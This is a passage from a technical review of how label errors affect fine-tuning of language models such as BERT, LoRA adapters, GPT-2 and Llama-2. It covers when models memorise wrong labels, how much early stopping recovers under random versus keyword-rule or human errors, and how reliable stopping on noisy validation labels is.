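| BitFit | 0.078% | 48.1 | 43.5 | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.024% | 47.7 | 45.7 | 83.2 | 77.2 |

On SST-5 the peaks are within about a point of each other, but full fine-tuning ended 12.4 points below its peak and LoRA only 2.1 points below. A developer who uses LoRA therefore has less to gain from a good stopping rule. Kim and colleagues used learning rates about ten times higher for the methods that train few parameters, so slow learning does not explain the difference. The training losses show that these methods fitted the wrong labels less closely, but their limited capacity also made them fit the correct labels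 less well than they did on a dataset without errors.

Most of LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning disappeared when the label errors depended on the input. With 60% noise of this kind on SST-5, full fine-tuning fell by 5.9 points from its peak and LoRA fell by 4.4. Errors that depend on a review's content may take fewer parameters to fit than random errors.

Kim and colleagues' method, CleaR, is designed to reserve the limited capacity for correct labels. After a few warm-up epochs, it uses each example's training loss to estimate the probability $p$ that the label is correct. In every layer, the example passes through the trainable module with probability $\gamma p$, where $\gamma$ is at most 1, and otherwise bypasses it. With LoRA on BANKING77, this raised the late accuracy in the table from 77.5% to 83.5%, less than a percentage point below CleaR's peak.

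A later test varied the rank of the correction. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on news topics for 50 epochs. With ranks of 2 and 4, the model could not fit all the wrong labels. With ranks of 32 and 64, it came close to fitting every label even when 40% were wrong, and higher ranks also led to earlier memorisation. Steele's explanation is that a correction of rank $r$ has only

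$$r(d + k - r)$$

degrees of freedom, or 6,128 for rank 4 in a matrix of BERT's size. Once the training examples outnumber these, there are some sets of labels that the correction cannot fit. The bound covers one matrix and the least favourable labels, so it cannot predict when a whole network will start to memorise. The experiments also lack a comparison with full fine-tuning and include several single runs. They support a link between rank and memorisation, but Kim and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning.

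### Results with GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2

Most of these experiments used models with about 100 million parameters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) extends the range to seven billion. It covers GPT-2, with all 124 million parameters trained, as well as Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, both trained with LoRA on top of compressed weights. The tasks were judging whether a review is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. The first two tasks had 10,000 training examples each, and translation had 20,000.

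The experimenters corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples with label errors, typing mistakes or grammar mistakes. For label errors, they replaced the target with the opposite sentiment, the answer to another question or an unrelated French sentence, depending on the task. The typing and grammar mistakes were only in the input. The table shows how label errors affected scores on a test set of 1,000 correct examples. The scores are accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering and BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

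| Task | Model | No errors | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
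| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Label errors lowered scores much more than mistakes in the input did. With typing or grammar mistakes, 53 of the 54 scores stayed within three points of the score without errors, and the other rose by more than three points.

The individual figures for label errors are less dependable. Llama-2 answered questions less accurately when 30% of the training answers were wrong than when 40% were. When the experimenters repeated its sentiment run at 40% wrong labels with three other random seeds, it scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Memorising individual reviews can hardly explain the 27.2%, since a model that had only memorised reviews should still get about half of new ones right. The model may have learned to reverse the labels, or it may have produced text that was not a valid label, which would also count as wrong.

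For GPT-2, the 75.5% accuracy in the table comes from flipping the labels of reviews chosen for their influence on the model. Random flips at the same rate left an accuracy of 82.3%. The larger loss is therefore a poor estimate of what careless annotators would cause.

The study provides limited evidence about when to stop training. It does not report accuracy during training or how many wrong labels the models memorised, and seven of the nine combinations of model and task ran for only two or three epochs. Some of the losses in performance may come from memorisation, which an earlier checkpoint would reduce. Others may come from too little training, which stopping earlier would make worse, since flipping 40% of the labels reduces the training signal towards the right answer to a fifth of its normal strength. To separate the two causes, the experimenters would need to score each checkpoint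 on correct validation labels and on the corrupted training examples.

The study also compared the representations of models trained with and without label noise, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two representations have the same geometry. Two models trained on correct labels with different seeds scored at least 0.89, while comparisons with models trained on noisy labels scored between 0.11 and 0.42. The change was usually largest in the later layers, which held most of the information about the task. This need not conflict with Dankers and Titov's finding that early layers are important, because a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through the network.

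LoRA did not protect GPT-2 from wrong labels in the sentiment task. With 40% of the labels wrong, GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. But these runs lasted three epochs, and Kim and colleagues found large differences in scores only late in 20-epoch runs. LoRA probably helps mainly when training goes on long enough for full fine-tuning to memorise many wrong labels.

### Short training as a fixed stopping rule

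Developers often fine-tune language models for one to three epochs. This works like early stopping without a validation set, because the model sees each wrong label at most three times before training ends.

The linear model shows why the number of epochs matters. Let $a$ be the learning rate, $n$ the number of examples, $b$ the number in each batch and $E$ the number of epochs. Training takes $nE/b$ steps, so $t = anE/b$. The shared pattern has an eigenvalue of about 1 and a single headline's quirk one of about $1/n$, which gives

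$$\text{shared pattern fitted} \approx 1 - e^{-anE/b}, \qquad \text{quirk fitted} \approx 1 - e^{-aE/b}.$$

Only the first expression depends on the size of the dataset. With 10,000 headlines, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01, one epoch fits 96% of the shared pattern and 0.03% of each quirk. With 1,000 headlines, the model needs ten epochs to fit as much of the pattern, and by then it has fitted ten times as much of each quirk. A short training run is therefore safest when the dataset is large. The optimisers used for language models rescale each update, so the formulas describe them only roughly.

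BERT was still in the settling phase in its fourth epoch on CoNLL03, so a three-epoch run would have ended before it memorised many wrong labels. But no single number of epochs is safe for every model. The small transformers that Du and colleagues trained on addition began to memorise wrong answers only after about 250 epochs.

Several changes could make a model memorise wrong labels within three epochs. A higher learning rate or smaller batches increase $a/b$. If the same wrong label appears in ten copies of an example, the model trains on it ten times per epoch. Larger models may also memorise faster, as Liu and Lu found for networks with more capacity. Perhaps a larger network represents individual examples more distinctly, which would strengthen the quirks. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* did not measure memorisation, so it cannot show whether this happens in large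 language models. Its scores also show no simple relation to the length of training. GPT-2 lost 64% of its translation score with 40% label errors after 30 epochs, but Llama-2 lost only 3% after ten.

A developer can check whether a given training length leads to memorisation by flipping a few hundred training labels at random and recording, after each epoch, how often the model reproduces the flipped labels. If the model still gives the original labels at the end, it has probably memorised few of the other random errors either. The check does not detect whether the model has learned systematic errors, because it can learn a keyword rule from many different headlines in a single epoch.

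## How the benefit changes with the rate and kind of label error

Early stopping helps far more against a careless annotator's errors than against those of a keyword rule, even when both get the same share of labels wrong. The clearest figures come from Zhu and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT on correct labels, on labels with random errors at several rates, and on labels from keyword rules. Each time, they compared the final model with the checkpoint that scored best on a noisy validation set.

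### Random errors

For the random errors they used AG-News, the four-topic news dataset, and IMDB, a set of film reviews that are either positive or negative. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs for these two datasets and ten for the keyword-labelled ones. The last column shows how much of the damage stopping undid:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{stopped} - \text{final}}{\text{stopped, correct labels} - \text{final}}.$$

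| Training labels | Final model | Stopped | Gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, correct | 94.07 | 94.40 | 0.33 | |
| AG-News, 40% uniform | 84.48 | 92.40 | 7.92 | 80% |
| AG-News, 60% uniform | 61.61 | 89.53 | 27.92 | 85% |
| AG-News, 70% uniform | 43.78 | 85.49 | 41.71 | 82% |
| AG-News, 20% single-flip | 90.46 | 93.80 | 3.34 | 85% |
| AG-News, 40% single-flip | 76.06 | 92.33 | 16.27 | 89% |
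| AG-News, 45% single-flip | 64.74 | 88.94 | 24.20 | 82% |
| IMDB, correct | 94.03 | 93.98 | −0.05 | |
| IMDB, 20% flipped | 86.34 | 92.13 | 5.79 | 76% |
| IMDB, 40% flipped | 65.05 | 85.88 | 20.83 | 72% |
| IMDB, 45% flipped | 58.97 | 80.12 | 21.15 | 60% |
| Yorùbá, correct | 74.11 | 74.45 | 0.34 | |
| Yorùbá, keyword rules, 33% wrong | 63.88 | 64.72 | 0.84 | 8% |
| Hausa, correct | 83.02 | 83.55 | 0.53 | |
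| Hausa, keyword rules, 50% wrong | 46.98 | 46.97 | −0.01 | 0% |

On AG-News, the gain rises from 8 points with 40% uniform noise to 42 points with 70%. The share recovered stays between 80% and 89% at every rate and for both kinds of random error, so the gain grows mainly because more frequent random errors do more damage to the final model.

A simple comparison gives a sense of why the final model suffers so much. Suppose a model that has fitted every label classifies a new review by a majority vote of the three most similar training reviews, all of which truly belong to the same class as the new one. With a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flipped, the vote is right with probability

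$$(1-\varepsilon)^3 + 3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2,$$

which is 90%, 65% and 57% for error rates of 20%, 40% and 45%. BERT's final scores on IMDB were 86%, 65% and 59%. BERT doesn't take votes, and the match may be a coincidence, but a model that relies on only a few similar examples would lose accuracy at about this pace.

An early checkpoint has learned mostly from patterns that thousands of examples share, so the correct label only has to be slightly more common than any wrong one. Even with 70% uniform noise, articles on a topic are still labelled with that topic more often than with any other. This small difference is easy to detect across 108,000 articles, and the stopped model scores 85%. Baygorrea and Gomes found similar resilience in small networks trained on handwritten digits. After five epochs, the networks predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images when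 20% of labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong.

The kind of random error affects the final model more than the stopped one. At an error rate of 40%, the stopped models score almost the same under uniform and single-flip noise, but the final model scores eight points lower under single-flip noise. Early stopping therefore gains twice as much against single-flip noise. Similar articles often share the same wrong label under single-flip noise, but seldom do under uniform noise, which divides the wrong labels among three topics.

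The gain can't keep growing as the error rate rises. If half the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong at random, they contain no information about the true class, and the stopped model can do no better than the final one. On IMDB, the gain barely changes between 40% and 45% errors, where the final model loses 6.1 points and the stopped model loses 5.8. The stopped model's results also vary more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points at 45% errors compared with 0.2 at 20%.

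### Errors from keyword rules

Early stopping did almost nothing for the two datasets with keyword labels. The 0.84-point gain on Yorùbá is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.7, so it may be due to chance. On Hausa there was no gain, and even choosing the checkpoint with correct validation labels would have added only about a point, because none of the checkpoints was good.

The error rate alone cannot explain how much wrong labels lower the early-stopped model's score. With 33% of the Yorùbá labels wrong, the model scored 9.7 points lower than with correct labels. On AG-News, uniform noise had to reach 70% to cause a similar drop.

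The training losses may explain why. An example's cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the label in the training set. Suppose a checkpoint gives "Central bank raises rates" a 94% probability of being about business and 2% of being about sport. The loss is 0.06 if the label is business and 3.9 if it is sport. When wrong labels have much higher losses than correct ones, the model is still predicting the true classes. Zhu and colleagues saw this on AG-News with 70% uniform noise, where the losses at the stopping point formed two groups with very little overlap.

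With keyword labels, the two groups overlapped much more. Suppose the same checkpoint gives "Senegal striker joins Spanish club" a 90% probability of having the label Africa. That wrong label then has a loss of only 0.11, about as low as many correct labels, while the correct label, sport, would have a loss of at least 2.3. The overlap therefore means BERT already predicted many of the wrong labels by the stopping point. Using an earlier checkpoint would help only if it had learned the right topics without the keyword rule, and the accuracies show no sign of such a checkpoint.

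Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, tried to remove the wrong labels from the same two datasets. They divided the training headlines into parts, trained BERT on all but one part, and measured the loss on the remaining part. Discarding the headlines with the highest losses lowered the error rate only from 50% to 47% in Hausa and from 33% to 31% in Yorùbá. BERT had not trained on the headlines it was scoring, so it could not have memorised their labels. However, a headline was discarded only if its loss exceeded a threshold of at least 6, which means that BERT gave its label a probability below 0.25%. A lower threshold might have removed more wrong labels, but also more correct ones.

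The Hausa errors were also very uneven. The rules often labelled politics headlines "Nigeria" and put headlines from many classes under "World". For the class "Nigeria", wrong labels outnumbered correct ones, so the noise was not class-preserving even on average over the whole class. In the Yorùbá training set, the right label was the most common in every class, yet early stopping helped little there too. A class can have mostly correct labels and still contain a recognisable group of headlines whose labels are nearly all wrong.

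These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the kind of error, because the size of the dataset, the language and the model also differ from the AG-News experiments. The Yorùbá and Hausa training sets have only 1,340 and 2,045 headlines, averaging 13 and 10 words, and Zhu and colleagues used a multilingual version of BERT for them. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) avoids this problem by adding input-dependent errors to AG-News itself. The errors affected only articles that contained "AP" or "Reuters", the names of two news agencies, and the overall error rate was between 7.8% and 18.6%. The best accuracy during training was still well below the best accuracy with random errors. Early stopping can at most return a model to its best checkpoint, so it can't recover this lost accuracy.

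### Real and simulated errors on the same sentences

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, made a more thorough comparison by collecting seven sets of labels for the same 5,885 news sentences. The task was named-entity recognition, with four kinds of name. One set of labels is correct. The other six contain real errors from these sources:

- the experts who first annotated the dataset
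- crowd workers, with a majority vote on each word
- the same crowd workers, but with the correct label wherever at least one of them gave it
- automatic matching of names against knowledge bases such as Wikidata
- a vote among 16 automatic labellers, including rules, name lists and models trained on other text
- GPT-3.5, a large language model, which saw one worked example

For each real set, they created two simulated ones, one with uniform noise and one with class-dependent noise that matches how often the real labels confuse each pair of classes. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual model similar to BERT, for ten epochs on each version and tested it on correct labels.

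The table shows F1 scores. The last column shows the gain from ideal stopping with the real errors, where Merdjanovska and colleagues chose the epoch with the best test-set score. With correct training labels, the model scored 94.0.

| Source of errors | Wrong entities | Real errors | Class-dependent simulation | Uniform simulation | Gain from ideal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
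| Crowd, correct label if available | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 0.5 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge bases | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 automatic labellers | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 | 1.0 |

GPT-3.5's errors lowered the model's score by 31 points, while about the same amount of uniform noise lowered it by four. Most of the difference comes from which classes the labels confuse. Averaged over the six sets, the score falls from 91.4 with uniform noise to 76.9 with the class-dependent simulation and 74.4 with real errors. The class-dependent sets contained slightly more wrong entities than the real ones, so the effect of the sentences' content is probably somewhat larger than the 2.5-point difference between them.

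The kind of label error strongly affects when the model learns the errors. Merdjanovska and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs and scored the model after each one against both its training labels and the correct labels for the same sentences. With simulated class-dependent errors, the model at first agreed more with the correct labels and fitted the errors only later. With real errors, it agreed more with its training labels throughout training. In both cases, it had fitted nearly all its training labels by the end.

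They found the same pattern with a smaller model and with German text. On one of the crowd-labelled sets, a model with random starting weights also fitted the real errors early, so pretraining can't be the only cause. They call this immediate memorisation, but also suggest that the real errors follow patterns the model can learn, which would make them systematic errors in the sense used here. The real errors did not produce the settling phase that Tänzer and colleagues saw with random errors.

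The model's mistakes on new sentences support the systematic explanation. Missed names made up 65% of the errors in the knowledge-base labels and 65% of the trained model's mistakes. With the experts' labels, the most common error in both the labels and the model's predictions was giving a name the wrong type. Models trained on noisy labels often classified organisations as places, unlike models trained on correct labels.

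Ideal stopping gained at most 1.1 points over a ten-epoch run, even though it used test labels that no developer would have. Ten epochs may already have been short enough to avoid some memorisation, so the gain over the 100-epoch models could be larger. Merdjanovska and colleagues did not report ideal stopping for the simulated errors, so we can't tell how much more it would have gained there.

The sentences contained enough correct information to train a better model. Keeping only those whose labels were all correct raised the average score from 74.4 to 84.7. In the GPT-3.5 set, the score rose by 13 points even though only 1,705 training sentences were left. Training on all the sentences and stopping at the best epoch scored much lower.

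### Mistakes by sellers and annotators

A model that learns a systematic error should repeat it on examples it has never seen. Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) measured this in *AlleNoise*, using 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the online marketplace Allegro. Sellers had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, for example a mobile phone under batteries, and human experts supplied the correct categories.

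The researchers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa for ten epochs on the sellers' labels and on correct labels with 15% simulated errors added. They then counted how often the model predicted the seller's wrong category for mislabelled products in the validation set, which it had not trained on.

| Errors in training labels | Test accuracy | Wrong labels repeated on unseen products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | |
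| Uniform | 72.0 | about 0% |
| Class-dependent, between related categories | 71.8 | 2% to 8% |
| Class-dependent, between categories the model confuses | 70.8 | 2% to 8% |
| Sellers' own | 63.7 | up to 70% |

If sellers mislabel 15% of products and the model repeats 70% of those mistakes, it gets about 10.5% of all products wrong this way. The actual loss was 11.1 points. The two figures need not match exactly, since the model would have misclassified some of those products anyway, but repeated mistakes could account for most of the loss.

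Some categories had more wrong labels than correct ones. Sellers often listed safety shoes as ankle boots, for example, and put all kinds of car tyres under summer tyres. The sampling may have made the errors easier to learn. The researchers took correctly listed products from the most popular items and mislabelled ones from complaints and clean-ups, so the two groups may differ in other ways too.

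Rączkowska and colleagues reported results only for the last checkpoint, so they did not test early stopping. They did test early-learning regularisation, a method by Liu and colleagues that keeps a model's predictions close to its own early ones. It raised accuracy by about 1.3 points with class-dependent errors but by only 0.01 points with the sellers' errors. The method depends on early predictions being better than the labels, so stopping early probably would not have helped much with the sellers' errors either.

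Human mistakes are not always this damaging. Agro and Aldarmaki used labels from disagreeing annotators to create realistic errors at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. On TweetNLP, where the model labels the parts of speech in tweets, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.0% with correct labels to 82.1%, 74.5% and 73.0%. The first two losses are nearly as large as the error rates, as would happen if BERT repeated most of the annotators' mistakes. On SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, accuracy fell less, from 85.0% to 84.8%, 83.8% and 82.0%.

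Agro and Aldarmaki suggest that many SNLI examples are ambiguous, so the "wrong" label is often defensible. SNLI also has about 30 times as many training examples. Every run used early stopping with a noisy validation set, so the losses measure the damage that remains after stopping, not how much stopping prevented.

### Plain stopping and more elaborate methods

Researchers have developed many methods for training on wrong labels, and most are more complicated than early stopping. Zhu and colleagues compared four of them with BERT and plain stopping:

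- Co-teaching trains two networks at once. Each picks the low-loss examples in a batch for the other to train on.
- A noise matrix converts the model's predicted probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the given labels, using the rate at which each class turns into each other class. The model trains on the converted probabilities, so it can predict the true class without penalty when the label is wrong.
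- A regularised noise matrix works in the same way, but the model learns the rates during training.
- Label smoothing mixes each label with a small probability for every class, which discourages very confident predictions.

All four also used early stopping on noisy validation labels. The table gives test accuracy for the conditions where the methods differed most.

| Training labels | Plain stopping | Co-teaching | Noise matrix | Regularised matrix | Label smoothing |
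|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 70% uniform | 85.5 | 84.7 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 86.6 |
| AG-News, 45% single-flip | 88.9 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| IMDB, 40% flipped | 85.9 | 89.4 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Yorùbá, keyword rules | 64.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 65.4 |
| Hausa, keyword rules | 47.0 | 31.7 | 46.6 | 35.4 | 46.4 |

The best method beat plain stopping by at most four points with random errors and 1.5 points with keyword labels. On Hausa, no method beat it. The best choice also changed from one dataset to the next, and a bad choice could lose up to 15 points. These small gains may be overstated, because Zhu and colleagues gave the noise matrix the true confusion rates and co-teaching the true error rate, both of which a developer would have to estimate.

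When label errors are random, the elaborate methods and early stopping mostly serve the same purpose. In Zhu and colleagues' example with 40% uniform noise, most of the methods kept BERT from memorising the wrong labels late in training, but its peak accuracy was not much higher than without them. The methods could still be useful to someone who can't validate the model at all.

Keyword errors undermine the assumptions behind two of the methods. Co-teaching treats a low loss as a sign that a label is correct, but many wrong keyword labels also have low losses. A noise matrix uses one set of error rates for a whole class, so it applies the same rates to sport headlines that name an African country and those that don't. None of the methods made the losses of correct and wrong labels easier to separate.

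Agro and Aldarmaki had slightly more success with CETA, which trains two different classifiers on a shared encoder and relies on examples where they agree. It scored 49.3% on Hausa and 68.1% on Yorùbá, two to three points above plain stopping, but did slightly worse than plain stopping on TweetNLP and SNLI. Their plain-stopping score for Yorùbá matches Zhu and colleagues' to the second decimal, and their score for Hausa matches Zhu and colleagues' figure for the final model, so they probably reused both. Their co-teaching results differ sharply from Zhu and colleagues', with 48.1% on Hausa instead of 31.7%, so much of the apparent difference between methods may depend on settings and implementation.

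### Larger models

All these experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and BERT and XLM-RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* covers models of up to seven billion parameters but does not compare checkpoints or test systematic errors. A larger model might learn the wrong rule from such errors even faster, or its pretraining might make it less likely to learn that rule.

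Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, question whether large models need early stopping even against random errors. They trained image networks from scratch on 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars, with each car labelled cat or dog at random. Small and shallow networks became worse at telling new cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy only after fitting every random label, and lost little accuracy afterwards. Results were similar when the researchers randomly labelled some of the cats and dogs instead of using cars.

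They also found a simpler model in which this can happen. It learns from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and in high dimensions the table of similarities between training examples is approximately

$$K \approx \mu_1^2\, C + \mu_\star^2\, I,$$

leaving out a constant term that does not affect the errors. Here $C$ measures how far the inputs point in the same direction, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term lets the model learn a rule that many examples share. The second lets it fit a single training label with almost no effect on its other predictions. When it makes predictions for new inputs, the finished model uses a pattern of strength $s$ in $C$ at only

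$$\frac{s}{s+b}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2},$$

of its full weight. A penalty of strength $b$ on large weights would have the same effect, and early stopping acts much like such a penalty. If $b$ is too small, the finished model overfits and stopping early helps. If $b$ is large enough, test error falls until the end of training, because the model already has all the restraint it needs. At the boundary between these cases, the finished model is better than any stopped model with any value of $b$.

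This theory covers random labels and a linear rule, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say it does not explain how deep networks come to behave similarly. Size alone can't prevent late losses. Their largest networks had about 100 parameters per training example, while BERT had about 1,000 per AG-News article and still lost 42 points late in training with 70% uniform noise. The lower error rate in their experiments may explain part of the difference. When 20% of two-class labels are random, half of those are right by chance, so only about 10% are wrong. BERT lost 3.3 points on AG-News with 20% single-flip noise, so it would not be very surprising if a larger model lost almost nothing at 10%.

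## Choosing when to stop if the validation labels also contain errors

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on AG-News with 40% uniform label noise. Choosing the checkpoint with noisy instead of correct validation labels lowered their result by only about 0.1 points. A short calculation shows why uniform noise does so little harm here, but it does not apply to every kind of error.

### Uniform errors keep checkpoints in the right order

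Suppose there are two classes, and random errors have flipped a share $\eta$ of the validation labels. Let $e$ be a checkpoint's clean error, the share of its predictions that are wrong. A prediction disagrees with the given label when exactly one of the two is wrong. Only the label is wrong for a share $(1-e)\eta$ of the examples, and only the prediction is wrong for a share $e(1-\eta)$. The noisy error is therefore

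$$(1-e)\eta + e(1-\eta) = e(1-2\eta) + \eta .$$

With $c$ classes, a wrong prediction matches the given label with probability $\eta/(c-1)$, since a label error may go to any of the other classes. The same addition then gives the formula that Toner and Storkey prove in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*:

$$\text{noisy error} = \text{clean error} \times \left(1 - \frac{c\eta}{c-1}\right) + \eta .$$

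The factor in brackets is positive as long as the noise is class-preserving, so clean and noisy error rank the checkpoints in the same order. With four classes and 40% of labels wrong, the factor is 0.47, and a three-point gain in clean accuracy raises noisy accuracy by 1.4 points. When 75% of labels are wrong, the factor is zero and every checkpoint has the same noisy accuracy. Above 75%, the order reverses, and the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy has the lowest noisy accuracy.

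Toner and Storkey checked the formula by training a network on MNIST's handwritten digits with 36% uniform label noise. They plotted accuracy on clean labels against accuracy on noisy labels after each of about 100 epochs, and the points lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

The derivation assumes that a label is equally likely to be wrong whether the model's prediction is right or wrong. This holds for uniform noise in held-out labels but fails on the training set once the model has memorised some of the wrong labels, so training accuracy cannot replace noisy validation accuracy.

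### Weaker guarantees for other kinds of error

Toner and Storkey state five results about choosing from a set of models, such as the checkpoints of one run. All five assume a validation set large enough to measure error against the noisy labels exactly.

1. Under uniform, class-preserving noise, the model with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error, whatever the models and the data.
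2. No other kind of noise guarantees this for every set of models and every dataset.
3. Under any class-preserving noise, if one of the models has the lowest clean error that any classifier could reach, it also has the lowest noisy error in the set.
4. If all wrong classes are equally likely but the error rate varies between inputs, the two rankings agree as long as each model's accuracy is uncorrelated with the error rate.
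5. Under class-dependent, class-preserving noise, there is an upper limit on the clean accuracy lost by choosing with noisy labels. It depends on the probabilities of the most and least common label errors and on the lowest noisy error in the set.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, had already proved a version of the third result for class-dependent noise, assuming that a perfect classifier exists. They also showed how closely a model approaches perfection as its noisy accuracy approaches the maximum:

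$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{\text{highest possible noisy accuracy} - \text{noisy accuracy}}{\text{smallest gap}} .$$

The gap for a class is the probability of its correct label minus that of its most common wrong label. With 45% single-flip noise, the gap is 0.10 and the highest possible noisy accuracy is 55%. A model that scores 54% could therefore have a clean error of up to 10%. Checkpoints from a real run are seldom perfect, so this bound is little help in deciding which of two mediocre ones is better.

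The fourth result covers noise that is heavier on some inputs than on others. Suppose a model sorts headlines into two topics, and random errors flip 10% of the labels on clear headlines and 30% on ambiguous ones, with equal numbers of each. One checkpoint gets every clear headline and 80% of the ambiguous ones right, while another gets 80% of the clear headlines and every ambiguous one right. Both have a clean accuracy of 90%, but measured against the noisy labels, the first scores 76% and the second 72%. Noisy validation therefore favours the checkpoint that does better where the labels are more reliable.

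Class-dependent noise can also mislead because some mistakes match the wrong labels more often than others. Toner and Storkey describe a three-class problem in which each example has a 60% chance of getting its correct label, a 35% chance of one particular wrong label and a 5% chance of the other. A model that is right on 60% of examples and predicts the common wrong label on the rest has an accuracy of 50% against the noisy labels. A model that is right on 70% and predicts the rare wrong label on the rest scores only 43.5%, so choosing the model with the higher noisy accuracy would mean choosing the worse one.

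The upper limit on the loss in accuracy does not rule out large losses either. With 40% single-flip noise and a best noisy accuracy of 50%, this limit allows the chosen model to be 33 points less accurate than the best one.

Choosing a model by its accuracy on noisy labels can greatly reduce its clean accuracy, as happened with decision trees. Toner and Storkey fitted trees of increasing depth to artificial data in three classes, with 42% single-flip noise. The depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18% below the best. The dataset had only 2,000 examples, so sampling error may account for part of this gap. When they trained a small neural network on the same data, however, its clean and noisy accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

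### How well noisy stopping works for neural networks

The network's result was typical. Toner and Storkey trained image classifiers from scratch on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions, running each of the 60 combinations three times. They compared stopping on noisy validation accuracy, stopping on clean validation accuracy, and training for a fixed 100 to 150 epochs. Both stopping rules ended training after ten epochs without improvement. The table gives clean test accuracy, in per cent, for eight of the datasets with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

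| Dataset | Kind of error | Noisy stopping | Clean stopping | No stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | uniform | 88.4 | 88.3 | 34.2 |
| FashionMNIST | uniform | 83.2 | 83.0 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | uniform | 59.5 | 63.7 | 37.2 |
| MNIST | class-dependent | 95.3 | 95.3 | 83.3 |
| FashionMNIST | class-dependent | 72.8 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | class-dependent | 83.6 | 83.6 | 84.5 |
| MNIST | input-dependent | 97.4 | 97.5 | 92.8 |
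| EMNIST | input-dependent | 91.6 | 92.4 | 91.5 |

Noisy stopping matched clean stopping in 93% of the 60 settings and beat training without stopping in 75%. The standard for a match was lenient, since the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages only had to overlap. On EMNIST with a squared-error loss, noisy stopping averaged 53.9% and clean stopping 75.1%, which still counted as a match because the noisy-stopping runs had a standard deviation of 28 points. But most of the other differences were small.

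Toner and Storkey also varied the error rate on two datasets. Stopping based on noisy validation labels gave almost the same accuracy as stopping based on clean ones until the noise was no longer class-preserving, when the results immediately diverged. This happened at a noise setting of 33% on MNIST with class-dependent errors and 90% on FashionMNIST with uniform errors.

Their theory does not predict such good results for class-dependent noise, and they offer a partial explanation based on how networks learn. If every kind of mistake becomes rarer until a certain epoch and more common after it, clean and noisy accuracy must both peak at that epoch. They counted the mistakes of a network trained on three MNIST digits with 45% of labels wrong. Predictions of the more common wrong label were rarest at epoch 5 and predictions of the less common one at epoch 6, or the order was reversed with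 a gap of at most one epoch. A test with five classes of CIFAR images gave a similar result.

This explanation fails when a model learns a wrong rule, because one kind of mistake then becomes more common while others become rarer. Suppose a keyword rule wrongly labels 10% of headlines "Africa", in both the training and validation sets, and labels the rest correctly. An early checkpoint classifies 60% of the mislabeled headlines correctly, predicts "Africa" for the other 40%, and is right on 85% of the correctly labeled headlines. Its clean accuracy is 82.5% and its noisy accuracy is 80.5%. A later checkpoint has learned the rule completely and is right on 90% of the correctly labeled headlines. Clean accuracy has fallen to 81%, but noisy accuracy has risen to 91%.

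A larger validation set with the same errors would only make the developer more confident in the wrong checkpoint. With the keyword labels on the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, choosing a checkpoint using noisy validation labels lowered performance by one to two points, although none of the checkpoints was good. The same problem can arise when a weak supervisor labels both the training and validation sets.

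### How many noisy labels a validation set needs

Even under uniform noise, a finite validation set can rank checkpoints wrongly by chance. Suppose there are two classes and 30% of the labels are wrong. If clean accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, noisy accuracy falls from 66.0% to 64.8%, so a three-point difference shrinks to 1.2 points.

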